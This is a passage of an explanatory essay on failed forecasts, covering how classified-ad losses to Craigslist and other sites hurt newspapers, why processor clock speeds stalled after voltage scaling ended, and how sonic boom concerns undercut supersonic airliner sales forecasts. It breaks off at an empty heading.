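In March 2001, John Sturm, head of the Newspaper Association of America, called the previous year's growth respectable "across the board" (MediaPost, *Ad Spending in Newspapers Hit $48.7 Billion in 2000*, 2001). In a December 2005 press release, the association took rising retail and classified revenue as a sign of advertisers' "continued confidence in newspapers" (WhatTheyThink, *Print And Online Newspaper Advertising Up 2.4 Percent In Q3*, 2005). Both statements show what the industry believed, but neither includes a figure for a later year.

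Someone in 2000 might have expected newspapers to keep their share of the economy. American economic output, before adjusting for inflation, grew by about 41% from 2000 to 2009, so that forecast would have put print advertising at about \$69 billion in 2009. The actual figure was \$24.8 billion.

For several years the error would have been easy to excuse, because advertising revenue recovered from the 2001 recession to reach a record \$49.4 billion in 2005. The last quarter of that year was the best ever for classifieds, according to Nieman Lab (2010), although their best full year was still 2000. Inflation hid some of the weakness. In constant prices, advertising revenue was about a tenth lower in 2005 than in 2000.

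By April 2006, people in the business openly disagreed about the value of traditional media. *Finding Revenue in The Classifieds* (2006) quotes Ari Jacoby, who ran an advertising firm, as saying that the market was undervaluing it. Investors evidently thought otherwise, since the share prices of large newspaper companies were falling or stagnant. Web traffic offered support for both views. The 20 largest newspaper sites had five times as many visitors as Craigslist, but in February 2006 Craigslist had more page views than all 20 combined.

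Leslie Bernhard, who ran a company that sold classified software to publishers, argued that the internet would bring print new customers. When the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* asked people placing an online advertisement whether they also wanted it in the paper, 45% said yes. This was weak evidence for her argument because the question reached only people who had already chosen a newspaper's website, not those who had gone to Craigslist.

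### How a free listing site broke up the bundle

A newspaper sold news and classified advertising as one product, and readers bought it for either or both. Advertisers paid to reach those readers, and their money covered much of the cost of reporting, which is high and does not depend on how many copies the paper sells. In a 1999 to 2001 survey used by Djourelova and colleagues, 63% of newspaper readers said they read the general news and 34% the classifieds.

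A listing site can publish classifieds without news, so it needs no reporters and can survive without charging for notices. Adding a notice costs it almost nothing, while a newspaper has to print and deliver every line. The notices are easy to search, and people can post or remove them at any time. The site also benefits from a network effect, because buyers go where there are many listings and sellers go where there are many buyers. A newspaper had the same advantage in its own city, which is one reason it could charge so much, but it could lose that advantage as listings moved online.

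Craigslist wasn't trying to earn as much as it could. *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets* (Seamans and Zhu, 2010) cites an estimate that it took in about \$150 million in 2009 and could have taken in at least \$1 billion. Newspapers' classified revenue that year was more than \$13 billion lower than in 2000. Some of the other sites that competed with newspapers did charge, such as Monster for jobs and eBay for used goods. But when advertisers switched to free listings, they kept the money they would have spent, so an analyst who judged the threat by Craigslist's revenue would have badly underestimated it.

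Seamans and Zhu use a small model to show how losing classified advertisers affects the rest of the business. Let $S$ be the number of potential readers and $p$ the price of the paper, on a scale where nobody buys at a price of 1. Circulation is then $D = S(1-p)$. Let $m$ and $n$ measure the pools of potential classified and display advertisers, where display advertisements are the larger ones that appear beside the news. Each advertiser will pay more when more people read the paper. If the publisher sets all its prices to maximize profit, the results are

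$$p = \frac{4 - m - n}{8}, \qquad a = \frac{D}{2},$$

where $a$ is the rate for an advertisement of either kind. The price of the paper rises as the number of advertisers falls. While advertisers are plentiful, the publisher keeps the paper cheap because every extra reader makes its advertising space more valuable. When advertisers leave, that reason weakens.

As an invented example, let $m$ and $n$ both equal 1, and suppose that a listing site then takes away half of the potential classified advertisers. The best price for the paper rises by 25%, and circulation falls by 8%. Classified revenue falls by 54%, and display revenue falls by 8% even though no display advertiser has found a better place to advertise. The publisher's total revenue falls by 16%.

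The model leaves out reporting. A real publisher that loses revenue can cut its newsroom, which makes the paper worse and drives away more readers, and then more advertisers. That feedback loop may matter more than the subscription price.

### What happened where Craigslist arrived

The effect of listing sites on newspapers is hard to measure because much else about the internet was changing at the same time. Craigslist is an unusually good case to study because it spread slowly. It served only the San Francisco Bay Area until 2000, then reached 115 locations by 2005 and 331 by 2008. It carried no news or display advertising, so its arrival in a city directly affected only the classified advertising part of the newspaper business.

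Seamans and Zhu compared newspapers before and after Craigslist entered their county. They also compared papers that had a manager for classified advertising, and so presumably relied on it, with papers that did not. If broadband hurt all newspapers in a county equally, this second comparison would cancel out its effect. Seamans reports the final results in *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*. At papers that relied on classifieds, classified rates fell by 20.7%, circulation fell by 4.4% and display rates fell by 3.1%, while subscription prices rose by 3.3%.

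The changes were in the directions the model predicts, but their sizes were different. In the model, classified and display rates fall by the same percentage as circulation, because advertisers pay only for readers. In the data, classified rates fell almost five times as much as circulation. Most of that drop must have come from newspapers cutting prices to compete with a free alternative, and the model doesn't include that competition. The estimate is also less certain than a figure given to one decimal place suggests. In the 2010 version, the fall in classified rates was statistically significant only by a loose standard, and it was not significant even by that standard when Seamans and Zhu used the number of notices on Craigslist as their measure instead of the site's presence.

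The published version of the study, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, is best known for estimating that people placing classified advertisements saved \$5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007, in 2000 dollars. That is a little over 1% of the roughly \$376 billion newspapers took in from advertising over those eight years. Seamans pointed out in *Craigslist costs US newspapers billions* (2013) that the study covered only Craigslist, and that the total for all listing sites could be larger. The study also left out three mostly national newspapers.

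Djourelova and colleagues collected data on more than 1,500 daily papers from 1995 to 2010. They first checked whether Craigslist had chosen places where newspapers were already weak. It had entered large counties with good internet access sooner, but after controlling for county size and internet access, they found no relation between when it entered and a paper's circulation, staff or reliance on classifieds. Visits to Craigslist rose as soon as a local site opened and kept rising for years, as expected from a network effect.

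They found that the average newspaper cut about 1.2 of its 21 listed jobs, or 6%, after Craigslist arrived. Papers with a classified manager cut about 14%, and their circulation per person fell by about 4%. Papers without one showed no clear change. This pattern is what one would expect if the loss of classifieds caused the damage, and a general move to the internet would not easily explain it. The jobs come from an industry yearbook that mostly lists managers and editors, so the figures may not apply to reporters or printers.

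The two studies disagree about what readers paid. Djourelova and colleagues, who had data for more years, found no rise in subscription prices. They think circulation fell because the papers got worse. *Craigslist and the destruction of newspapers* instead suggests that the damage was more to readership than to revenue, because people had enjoyed reading the listings. The survey data are evidence against this, because the people who stopped reading were those likely to be interested in news, while people likely to be interested in classifieds were no more inclined to stop than others.

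Political coverage suffered most. The 2021 draft of Djourelova and colleagues' study estimated that papers that relied on classifieds ran about 30% fewer articles about local members of Congress and candidates. Butts (2025), in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, reports an average drop of 12% from the published version. The published version also connects the loss of coverage to more party-line voting and more success for extreme candidates.

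Neither study can be used to measure how much of the national decline came from classifieds. Both compare newspapers with one another, so they can't detect the effect of anything that hurt all of them in the same year, including Monster and eBay, which served the whole country from the start. Of the newspapers in the later study, 45% never faced a local Craigslist site. The studies do establish that newspapers lost classified advertising to the internet and that the damage spread to the newsroom. Estimating how much this loss contributed to the total decline requires the industry's accounts.

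### How much of the decline classifieds explain

The table compares print advertising revenue, in billions of dollars, in 2000 (from MediaPost) and 2009 (from MarketingProfs' *Newspaper ad revenue plummeting*). The 2009 figure for national advertising is the total minus the other two categories.

| Type of advertising | 2000 | 2009 | Change | Share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | 19.6 | 6.2 | −68% | 56% |
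| Retail | 21.4 | 14.2 | −34% | 30% |
| National | 7.7 | 4.4 | −43% | 14% |
| All print | 48.7 | 24.8 | −49% | 100% |

Classifieds fell furthest, but retail and national advertising together also lost more than \$10 billion a year. Classifieds account for about half of the error in the forecast of \$69 billion for 2009. Replacing the forecast's classified component with the actual figure reduces the total to about \$47 billion, still almost twice what newspapers earned. Replacing the retail and national components instead reduces it to about \$46 billion.

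Classifieds made up a larger share of the lost revenue before the recession. In the third quarter of 2007, classified revenue was 17% lower than a year earlier, retail was 4.9% lower and national was 2.5% lower, according to MediaPost's *Online advertising continues to bolster newspapers*. The classified decline works out to about 70% of the dollars lost. Listing sites did not cause all of that decline, because the housing market was already weak and real estate agents were major customers.

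The recession then hit every category. MediaPost's *Ink Stains* reports that in the second quarter of 2009, classifieds fell by 40%, national advertising by 30% and retail by 25%. Over the full year, classifieds made up less than 40% of the loss in advertising. Recruitment advertising fell by nearly two-thirds that year, to a tenth of its level in 2000, as Poynter (2010) noted. Job sites can't have improved that much in twelve months, so most of the year's drop probably came from employers who had stopped hiring.

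Print advertising revenue fell from \$22.8 billion in 2010 to \$16.4 billion in 2014, while the economy grew. If the recession alone had caused the earlier losses, revenue would have recovered. The recession seems to have hastened a move away from print that advertisers would have made anyway, and they spent their money elsewhere once they had it again.

Much of the advertising went to Google and Facebook, which could show people advertisements based on what they searched for or who they were. Newspapers' own websites had looked like a replacement for print. Their advertising revenue grew from \$1.2 billion in 2003 to \$3.2 billion in 2007, or 27% a year, according to Pew Research Center's *Newspapers*. At that rate it would have reached about \$17 billion in 2014, slightly more than print advertising revenue that year, but it reached only \$3.5 billion. Even if its costs were as low as a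 listing site's, a newspaper's website could not reach as many people as a search engine or a social network.

Losing classifieds could have indirectly caused some of the display losses by lowering circulation. But Seamans and Zhu found that display rates fell by only 3.1% at the papers most exposed to Craigslist, while newspapers' retail and national revenue together fell by 36% between 2000 and 2009. The indirect effect would have to be many times larger than their estimate to change the division of losses much.

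The effect of falling readership is harder to separate, because it was both a cause and a result of lost advertising. Newspapers were losing readers before Craigslist, and fewer readers make every kind of advertising less valuable. But the amount readers paid rose slightly, from \$10.5 billion in 2000 to \$11.1 billion in 2020, although inflation had made each dollar worth about a third less by then.

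Lost classifieds account for a smaller share of the decline over longer periods. Advertising revenue was \$39.1 billion lower in 2020 than in 2000, according to Pew Research Center. Even if newspapers had lost all \$19.6 billion of their classified revenue by then, that would account for only about half of the drop. A more exact division isn't possible because the newspaper association's last full year of data is 2013, according to EMARKETER (2026), and later totals are estimates.

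More recent losses have other causes. *The State of Local News 2025*, from Northwestern's Local News Initiative, reports that almost 40% of local newspapers have disappeared in two decades, and cites falling readership, changes to search and the spread of AI among the industry's current problems. Djourelova and colleagues found no effect of Craigslist on the number of newspapers up to 2010, so the closures are weak evidence that Craigslist harmed newspapers. A few newspapers can still make money from the part of the bundle they kept. *The New York Times* had 12.2 million digital subscribers in February 2026, including people who subscribe only to its non-news products, according to Press Gazette's *US newspaper circulations 2025*.

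A broader description of the mechanism is that the internet let advertisers reach people without paying for journalism. This covers classifieds, search and social media, and would explain nearly all of the decline, but it would have been much less useful as a forecast. It doesn't indicate which revenue would go first or which companies would take it, and a publisher could have accepted it in 1995 while still expecting newspapers' own websites to win. Publishers could have used the narrower claim about classifieds to decide what to watch, but it would have missed half of the loss.

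### Early warnings without a date

Three decades before Craigslist, the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan wrote in *Understanding Media* (1964) that classified advertisements and stock-market prices were the bedrock of the press, and that the press would fold if people found another easy source of such information. He correctly saw that losing classified advertising would hurt newspapers, but the whole press did not fold. He gave no date because his prediction depended on an alternative that did not yet exist.

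In the early 1980s, several newspaper companies tested videotex, a system that sent pages of text over telephone lines to a screen in the home. Knight-Ridder, one of the largest chains, launched a videotex service called Viewtron in Florida in 1983, partly to defend its advertising against electronic rivals. The company spent about \$50 million on Viewtron and closed it in 1986. Customers needed special equipment, and too few signed up to create a network effect.

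Viewtron's failure could have led anyone who had heard McLuhan's warning to dismiss it. The idea behind the service was sound, but it needed cheap computers, cheap connections and enough people online in the same city, and these arrived at different times. A publisher who acted on the warning in 1983 lost money, while one who ignored it had almost two more decades of growing classified revenue.

The first warning with local figures came much later. Inman's *Craigslist pounds newspapers* (2004) describes a report in which the consulting firm Classified Intelligence estimated that Craigslist had cost Bay Area newspapers \$50 million to \$65 million in job advertising, and unknown amounts in other categories. Newspaper advertising peaked a year later, so publishers had time to act on the warning.

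Even so, the report would have led them to expect too small a loss. The Bay Area had about 7 million people, a little over 2% of the country's population. If the estimate was a yearly figure, and every other region lost job advertising at the same rate, newspapers would have lost between \$2 billion and \$3 billion a year. By 2009, their yearly revenue from classifieds of all kinds had fallen by more than \$13 billion. The estimate covered only one site and one category of advertising, and it was made while the number of users was still growing.

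Rick Edmonds wrote in a July 2025 Poynter article, excerpted by Slashdot, that executives were starting to recognize the problem by the early 2000s but did little about it. The main exception was the purchase of CareerBuilder, a job site similar to Monster, by Knight-Ridder, Tribune and Gannett. This gave them a share of online recruitment revenue, but advertisers were already moving to online sites, and owning one could not bring the advertisements back into the paper.

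## Processor clock speed: why it stalled while transistors kept shrinking

A processor works in steps timed by a clock, and a clock speed of one gigahertz (GHz) means a billion steps a second. The clock speeds of Intel's leading processors almost doubled every two years in the 1990s, and around 2001 the industry expected them to reach 10 to 30 GHz by 2010. Instead they stalled below 4 GHz around 2004, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing roughly as forecast. Clock speeds stalled mainly because engineers could no longer lower the voltage as transistors shrank, so faster chips would have overheated. Engineers had published the physics behind this and warned about heat before the stall began.

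### What the industry expected for 2010

In February 2001, Intel executive Gelsinger predicted in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that a processor in 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform more than a trillion operations a second. Soon afterwards, Design & Reuse's *Intel to describe functional blocks to enable 4.5- and 6-GHz processors* reported that Intel expected to ship 10 to 20 GHz chips by the end of the decade. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), a forecast agreed on by engineers from across the industry, put the fastest clocks at 1.7 GHz in 2001, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

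The table compares these forecasts with what Intel sold in 2010.

| | Forecast for 2010 | Intel's chips in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed (Gelsinger) | 20–30 GHz | up to 3.6 GHz |
| Clock speed (ITRS) | 11.5 GHz | up to 3.6 GHz |
| Transistors on a large server chip (ITRS) | 2.2 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Transistors per square centimetre, desktop chip (ITRS) | 552 million | about 490 million |
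| Supply voltage, high-performance chip (ITRS) | 0.6 V | a little over 1 V |
| Power, high-performance chip (ITRS) | 218 W | 130 W |

The server chip is Intel's eight-core processor code-named Nehalem-EX, and the desktop density comes from a six-core chip with 1.17 billion transistors. The forecast transistor count for the server chip was almost exactly right, but Intel needed more than twice the forecast area, so the transistors were less than half as dense as expected. Density depends heavily on how much of a chip is memory, which the roadmap's engineers expected to pack more than five times as tightly as logic. The desktop chip came within about 12% of its forecast density, while clock speed fell short of even the lower forecast by a factor of three.

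The clock forecast already allowed for one limit. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the roadmap's chapter on chip design, explains that clock speeds had doubled with each generation of manufacturing. Faster-switching transistors accounted for a factor of 1.4. The other factor of 1.4 came from dividing the processor's work into shorter steps, so that less had to happen between ticks. The engineers expected these shorter steps to stop helping with the generation due in 2004, because each step has a fixed overhead and some basic operations can't usefully be divided further. They assumed that clocks would then speed up only as fast as transistors did. They were right about the shorter steps. If they had instead assumed that clock speeds would keep doubling every two years, their forecast for 2010 would have been about 38 GHz.

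An earlier version of the roadmap came closer to actual 2008 clock speeds, but for the wrong reason. It forecast about 2.7 GHz for a clock that reaches across the whole chip, according to slides by Intel engineer Rusu (2001), and Intel's fastest desktop chips in 2008 ran slightly above 3 GHz. The forecast was low because it accounted for how slowly signals travel along thin wires. In the 2001 edition, engineers removed the wires from the calculation because designers could let a signal take several clock ticks to cross the chip, as they already did in the Pentium 4. This was a sound improvement to one component, but it made the roadmap's forecast much less accurate.

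### Why smaller transistors had been able to run faster

A chip uses energy each time its transistors switch, because switching charges and discharges small amounts of capacitance. The power this takes is approximately

$$P = C V^2 f,$$

where $C$ is the capacitance that switches, $V$ is the supply voltage and $f$ is the clock frequency.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor without making it run hotter. Engineers divide every dimension and every voltage by the same factor $k$, and multiply the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by $k$. The capacitance of each transistor then falls by a factor of $k$, and it can switch $k$ times as fast. Its power becomes

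$$P' = \frac{C}{k}\left(\frac{V}{k}\right)^2 (k f) = \frac{P}{k^2}.$$

The area of each transistor also falls by a factor of $k^2$, so power per unit of area stays the same. A manufacturer can fit $k^2$ times as many transistors on a chip, run them $k$ times as fast and cool the chip as before. Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by building transistors one-fifth the usual size, and their electrical measurements largely matched the predicted scaling.

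If voltage stays fixed while everything else follows the rule, power per unit of area rises by a factor of $k^2$ instead. Manufacturers typically shrink dimensions by a factor of 1.4 per generation, so it roughly doubles each generation. The table shows the change in power per unit of area over one generation under different choices.

| Choice | Voltage | Clock frequency | Power per unit of area |
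|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard's rule | ÷1.4 | ×1.4 | ×1.0 |
| Actual practice up to 2001 | ×0.85 | ×2 | ×2.0 |
| Fixed voltage, faster clock | ×1 | ×1.4 | ×2.0 |
| Fixed voltage, fixed clock | ×1 | ×1 | ×1.4 |

The second row uses the historical averages in ITRS. Heat was already increasing before voltage stopped falling, because designers had raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) found that power per unit of area had risen thirtyfold, or about five doublings, since the mid-1980s. If designers had kept to the rule, chips could have gone through several generations at fixed voltage before reaching the same temperature, although their clocks would have started out slower.

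### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should be off, but some electrons always have enough thermal energy to get across, so a small current leaks through. The leakage depends exponentially on the threshold voltage $V_t$:

$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_t/S}, \qquad S \geq \frac{k_B T}{q}\ln 10 \approx 60 \text{ millivolts at room temperature.}$$

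Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ is the absolute temperature and $q$ is the charge of an electron. Lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts therefore raises leakage at least tenfold, and lowering it by 120 millivolts raises it at least a hundredfold. The limit depends on temperature, not transistor size, so shrinking transistors does not improve it. It is worse on a hot chip, reaching about 70 millivolts at 80 °C.

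Engineers could ignore leakage for decades because thresholds started high. The typical transistor that Dennard and colleagues started from had a threshold of about 2 volts, so engineers could halve it several times before leakage mattered. By 2005 they could not lower it much further. Horowitz and colleagues calculated that the best threshold for a simple circuit running at 1 volt and 80 °C was 182 millivolts. Another step of Dennard's rule would have lowered it to 130 millivolts and raised leakage at least fivefold. Leakage in a well-optimized chip already used about 30% as much power as switching did, so after that step it would have used more power than switching.

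If engineers had instead kept the threshold fixed and lowered only the supply voltage, the chip would have slowed down, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. Supply voltages had fallen in step with transistor size since the mid-1990s, but starting with the generation introduced around 2001, they barely fell.

### How much of the error the voltage explains

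The roadmap's engineers assumed that the supply voltage of fast chips would fall from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.6 volts in 2010. Keeping it at 1.1 volts would have multiplied power by $(1.1/0.6)^2$, or about 3.4. To stay within the same power limit, designers would have had to cut the clock by the same factor, from 11.5 GHz to 3.4 GHz, which is close to the 3.6 GHz of Intel's fastest chips.

Correcting this one assumption removes almost the whole error, but the close match is partly luck. Intel's chips used 130 watts rather than the roadmap's 218, and at 130 watts the same calculation gives only 2 GHz. Designers must have saved power in other ways, such as switching off idle parts of the chip. The roadmap's clock speeds may also have been too high for its power limits even with falling voltage, in which case the test overstates the effect of voltage.

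Other evidence also points to heat. Transistors could switch fast enough for higher clock speeds, as Intel engineers showed in 2003 when they presented a small experimental processor core that ran at 10 GHz. In 2010 IBM sold a mainframe with a 5.2 GHz clock and a refrigerated cooling system that would have been impractical in an office computer. Better cooling allowed some extra speed, as it should if heat was the constraint, but IBM's clock speed was still less than half the roadmap's figure.

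Slow memory also made faster clocks less valuable. Gelsinger noted that processor clocks had become 50 times faster while the time to fetch data from main memory had hardly changed, so a processor could have run hundreds of instructions in the time it spent waiting for one piece of data. This weakened the case for raising clock speeds, but it would not have stopped anyone from building a faster chip.

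### Warnings and forecasts in the same documents

Dennard and colleagues identified the problem in the paper that introduced the rule, writing that a transistor's behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired". This was a particular concern for memory chips, which need low leakage. They considered lowering the chip's temperature by the same factor as the dimensions, to about −213 °C for a fivefold shrink. But that would have changed how easily electrons move through the silicon, and the rest of the rule would no longer have held. They did not estimate when leakage would become a problem for processors.

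The warnings of 2001 were much more specific. Gelsinger projected the power consumption of Intel's processors through 2008 if transistor counts and frequencies kept doubling every two years while voltage fell only slightly. He called the resulting figures "prohibitively large for any practical application". The Register (2001) quoted him as saying that no one wants "to carry a nuclear reactor in their laptop onto a plane". A well-known chart, reproduced in slides by Zhirnov (2003), showed the power density of Intel's chips rising past that of a hot plate and towards the levels of a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the Sun.

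Engineers working on the ITRS roadmap calculated that processors would exceed the limits of their packaging by a factor of more than 20 by 2016 if designers continued as before. Dividing the roadmap's 28.8 GHz clock forecast for 2016 by 20 gives 1.4 GHz. Intel's fastest mainstream desktop chips ran at about 4 GHz that year, so this crude correction, which uses only the roadmap's numbers, would have given a better forecast. It would have been too low by a factor of three, while the published forecast was too high by a factor of seven.

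The clock forecast survived partly because its calculation left out power. The calculation covered how fast transistors switch, how much work fits into one step and how long the nearest memory takes to respond. The power limits were in a separate table, and the engineers left future designers to reconcile them with the clock forecast, perhaps by using less logic or keeping more of it idle.

According to ITRS, companies also often treated the roadmap's numbers as targets to beat. A target can be useful even if nobody reaches it, but the clock forecast helped make the power problem worse. Engineers had read the past clock trend as a requirement for future transistors, and meeting it called for fast transistors that leaked heavily, as the chapter on chip design acknowledges.

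Past success probably made the warnings easier to discount. In 1989 Intel forecast clock speeds above 250 MHz for 2000, but the Pentium 4 launched in 2000 at 1.5 GHz. Gelsinger cited this underestimate shortly before making his own prediction. The industry had also overcome a power crisis in the 1980s by switching to CMOS circuits, which cut a processor's power use roughly tenfold. Engineers in 2001 could reasonably hope for a similar solution, but they had no comparable replacement for CMOS ready.

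### More cores instead of faster ones

In 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and then a 4 GHz version of the Pentium 4. The fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz. In 2005 the company began selling desktop chips with two cores, each a complete processor able to run its own program.

The ITRS roadmap had already assumed that chips would have several cores from the 2001 generation onwards, and that the number would double with each generation. It gives an example in which two cores at half the frequency and half the voltage do as much work as one core for a quarter of the power. The whole saving comes from the lower voltage. If voltage can't fall, two cores at half speed use as much power as one at full speed.

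In practice, designers could lower the voltage a little. If a 20% cut in voltage also lowers frequency by 20%, each core uses $0.8^3$, or about half, of its original power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and can do 1.6 times as much work.

A program gets that gain only if it can divide its work between the cores. If a tenth of the work must run in sequence, eight cores make the program at most 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Gelsinger expected demand to come from speech, vision and communications, which involve many calculations that a chip can do at the same time.

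His forecast of a trillion operations a second therefore did better than his forecast of clock speed, although not on the kind of chip he had in mind. Intel's six-core desktop processor of 2010 could perform about 160 billion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, a sixth of the predicted figure. But AMD's Radeon HD 4850 graphics chip had reached a trillion two years earlier, with 800 small arithmetic units and a clock speed of only 625 MHz.

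Later roadmaps relied more openly on parallel work. *The Technology Roadmap* (Kahng, 2010) cites a projection from the 2007 edition that a single chip would perform 220 trillion operations a second by 2022. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale that year with a clock below 2 GHz, could perform about 67 trillion at the usual 32-bit precision and nearly 1,000 trillion at the 16-bit precision common in AI. The chip therefore met the forecast at 16-bit precision but not at 32-bit.

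Clock speeds have risen only slowly since. Intel's Core i9-14900KS, a desktop processor released in 2024, could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, less than a quarter of the speed the roadmap had projected for 2016. New insulating materials and fin-shaped designs reduced leakage and brought transistors closer to the 60-millivolt limit, but not past it.

Transistor counts grew far more than clock speeds, and they kept rising after Dennard's rule broke down in about 2005. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that manufacturers could not have kept adding transistors for decades without the rule, because the chips would eventually have melted. That is a fair account of the years before the breakdown, but not of the growth since. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 3 billion transistors in 2010, and its Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion,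 spread over two pieces of silicon. Designers made this possible by holding clock speeds down, leaving parts of each chip idle and using many of the extra transistors for memory, which needs much less power than logic. They also accepted more heat. The 2010 chip drew about 250 watts, while a Blackwell processor can draw 1,000 watts or more and often needs liquid cooling.

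## Supersonic airliners: market forecasts and the sonic boom

In 1967 the US government expected airlines to buy 500 American supersonic airliners by 1990 if the aircraft could fly supersonically only over the sea, and 1,200 if they could also do so over land. American manufacturers never delivered one, and airlines flew only 14 Concordes, a smaller Anglo-French design. The United States banned supersonic airliners from its overland routes because of the sonic boom, the bang people on the ground hear when a supersonic aircraft passes. The ban explains the difference between 1,200 and 500, but the forecast of 500 already allowed for it and was still far too high.

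### Two forecasts from one assumption

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran the American supersonic airliner programme and chose Boeing over Lockheed at the end of 1966. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* describes the two companies' contest to build the first 1,800-mph jetliner, and a dispute among engineers, politicians and environmentalists over whether anyone should build it. The FAA based its sales forecasts partly on a 1966 demand study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that advises the government.

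A supersonic airliner offers travellers a shorter flight at a higher fare. A traveller who values an hour at $v$ dollars should accept the higher fare if

$$\text{extra fare} < v \times \text{hours saved}.$$

New York and Los Angeles are about 2,475 miles apart. The flight takes 4.4 hours at 560 mph and 1.4 hours at 1,800 mph, ignoring the climb and descent. Someone who values an hour at \$50 would pay up to \$150 more for the faster flight. If the aircraft has to stay below the speed of sound over land, it saves no time on this route, and the airline can't charge extra.

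Forecasters therefore had to decide whether to count such routes. The table gives the 1967 forecasts and two later ones.

| Year of forecast | Supersonic flight over land | Airliners expected | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Allowed | 1,200 | 1990 |
| 1967 | Not allowed | 500 | 1990 |
| 1980 | Not allowed | up to 300–500 | 2010 |
| 1996 | Not allowed over populated land | 925–1,270 | 2025 |

In 1967, before committing to build the aircraft, officials tested how much the sales forecast depended on whether airlines could use it over land. The forecast was 2.4 times as high if they could. The test reassured officials because the government expected to recover its investment by about the 300th sale, and even the lower forecast was above that, so the programme seemed worthwhile even if airlines could use the aircraft only over the sea.

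The boom also affected the design. In October 1966 Major General Maxwell, who headed the programme, asked Boeing whether an aircraft designed only for ocean routes, with no limit on its boom, would be significantly cheaper to run. Analysts continued to study the restricted market after the programme ended. *International Air Travel on Potential SST Routes* (Lewis, Al-Samarrie and colleagues, 1971), published five months after Congress stopped funding the aircraft, forecast long-distance travel over water to 1990.

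### Why the boom follows the aircraft

An aircraft creates pressure changes as it pushes air aside. Below the speed of sound, these changes travel ahead of the aircraft, so the air begins to move before it arrives. Above that speed, the aircraft outruns them, and they pile up into shock waves that trail behind it in a cone. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the shock waves from different parts of the aircraft usually merge on the way down into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail.

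An aircraft makes a sonic boom for as long as it stays supersonic, not only when it passes the speed of sound. The cone of shock waves moves with the aircraft, and everyone it passes over hears the boom once. The affected strip is roughly a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. If an airliner flies supersonically for 2,200 miles at 60,000 feet, its boom reaches about 130,000 square miles, an area larger than Italy. Any route across the United States would have towns within a strip 60 miles wide.

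Engineers measure the boom by its overpressure, the amount by which it briefly raises the air pressure, in pounds per square foot (psf). A standard approximation is

$$\Delta p \propto \frac{\sqrt{p_a\,p_g}\,(M^2-1)^{1/8}\,A^{1/2}}{h^{3/4}\,l^{1/4}},$$

where $p_a$ and $p_g$ are the air pressures at the aircraft and at the ground, $M$ is its speed as a multiple of the speed of sound (its Mach number), $h$ is its altitude and $l$ is its effective length. $A$ is an effective cross-section. Part of it comes from the aircraft's body and part from its lift, and the lift part is proportional to the aircraft's weight divided by $p_a$.

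Speed has little effect on the boom's overpressure once the aircraft is well above Mach 1. Altitude has more effect, but flying higher helps a heavy aircraft less than a light one. Climbing from 40,000 to 60,000 feet would cut the overpressure by 54% if the boom came only from the body, but by just 26% if it came only from lift, because a wing has to disturb thin air more to carry the same weight. If the boom came only from lift, doubling the weight would raise the overpressure by 41%. A large airliner carrying enough fuel to cross an ocean is heavy, so its designers could not get rid of the boom just by making it fly higher.

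### The Oklahoma City tests

The American airliner's sonic boom was limited to 1.5 psf in cruise, less than a tenth of one percent of normal air pressure, and 2.0 psf during acceleration. The FAA wanted to know whether people would put up with such booms. From February to July 1964, military aircraft made 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, on a schedule of eight a day. Researchers from the National Opinion Research Center interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times each and asked whether they could learn to live with eight booms a day indefinitely. Borsky reports the results in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*.

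| Stage | Average overpressure (psf) | Could accept eight booms a day | Felt like complaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 | over 90% | 16% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 | 81% | 23% |
| Final 7 weeks | 1.60 | 73% | 22% |

Borsky concluded that the overwhelming majority felt they could live with the booms. But the booms reached the overpressure planned for the airliner only in the last stage, when 27% said they could not accept them. The share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37% in the first stage to 56% in the last. The test also did not show how people would react to booms at night, which a busy airline network would probably have caused.

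Fewer than 5% of residents complained to the FAA, but that is a poor measure of how many objected. Borsky found that 70% did not know where to complain, and only 4% thought they had a very good chance of changing anything. Residents also filed 4,530 damage claims, although the test houses showed nothing worse than small cracks in paint.

Borsky attributed most of the increase in annoyance to stronger booms. But acceptance did not fall most when the booms strengthened most. It fell by at least 9 percentage points when the overpressure rose by 9%, and by 8 points when it rose by 30%. People may have been getting tired of the booms. In a commentary printed with the report, Gordon Bain of the FAA and John Dunning, chair of the National Academy of Sciences committee on sonic booms, noted that deliberately reducing the booms in July had no apparent effect on people's reactions. They also suggested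 other explanations, including a new type of aircraft with a sharper boom and organized opposition to the tests.

Dunning and Bain called for more research and did not declare the booms acceptable. They also asked how large a majority the government would need before it could call a level of boom acceptable to the public, which could not be determined from the survey. If, for example, 40 million people lived under a country's flight paths and 27% of them objected, almost 11 million people would be opposed.

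### The warnings and the ban

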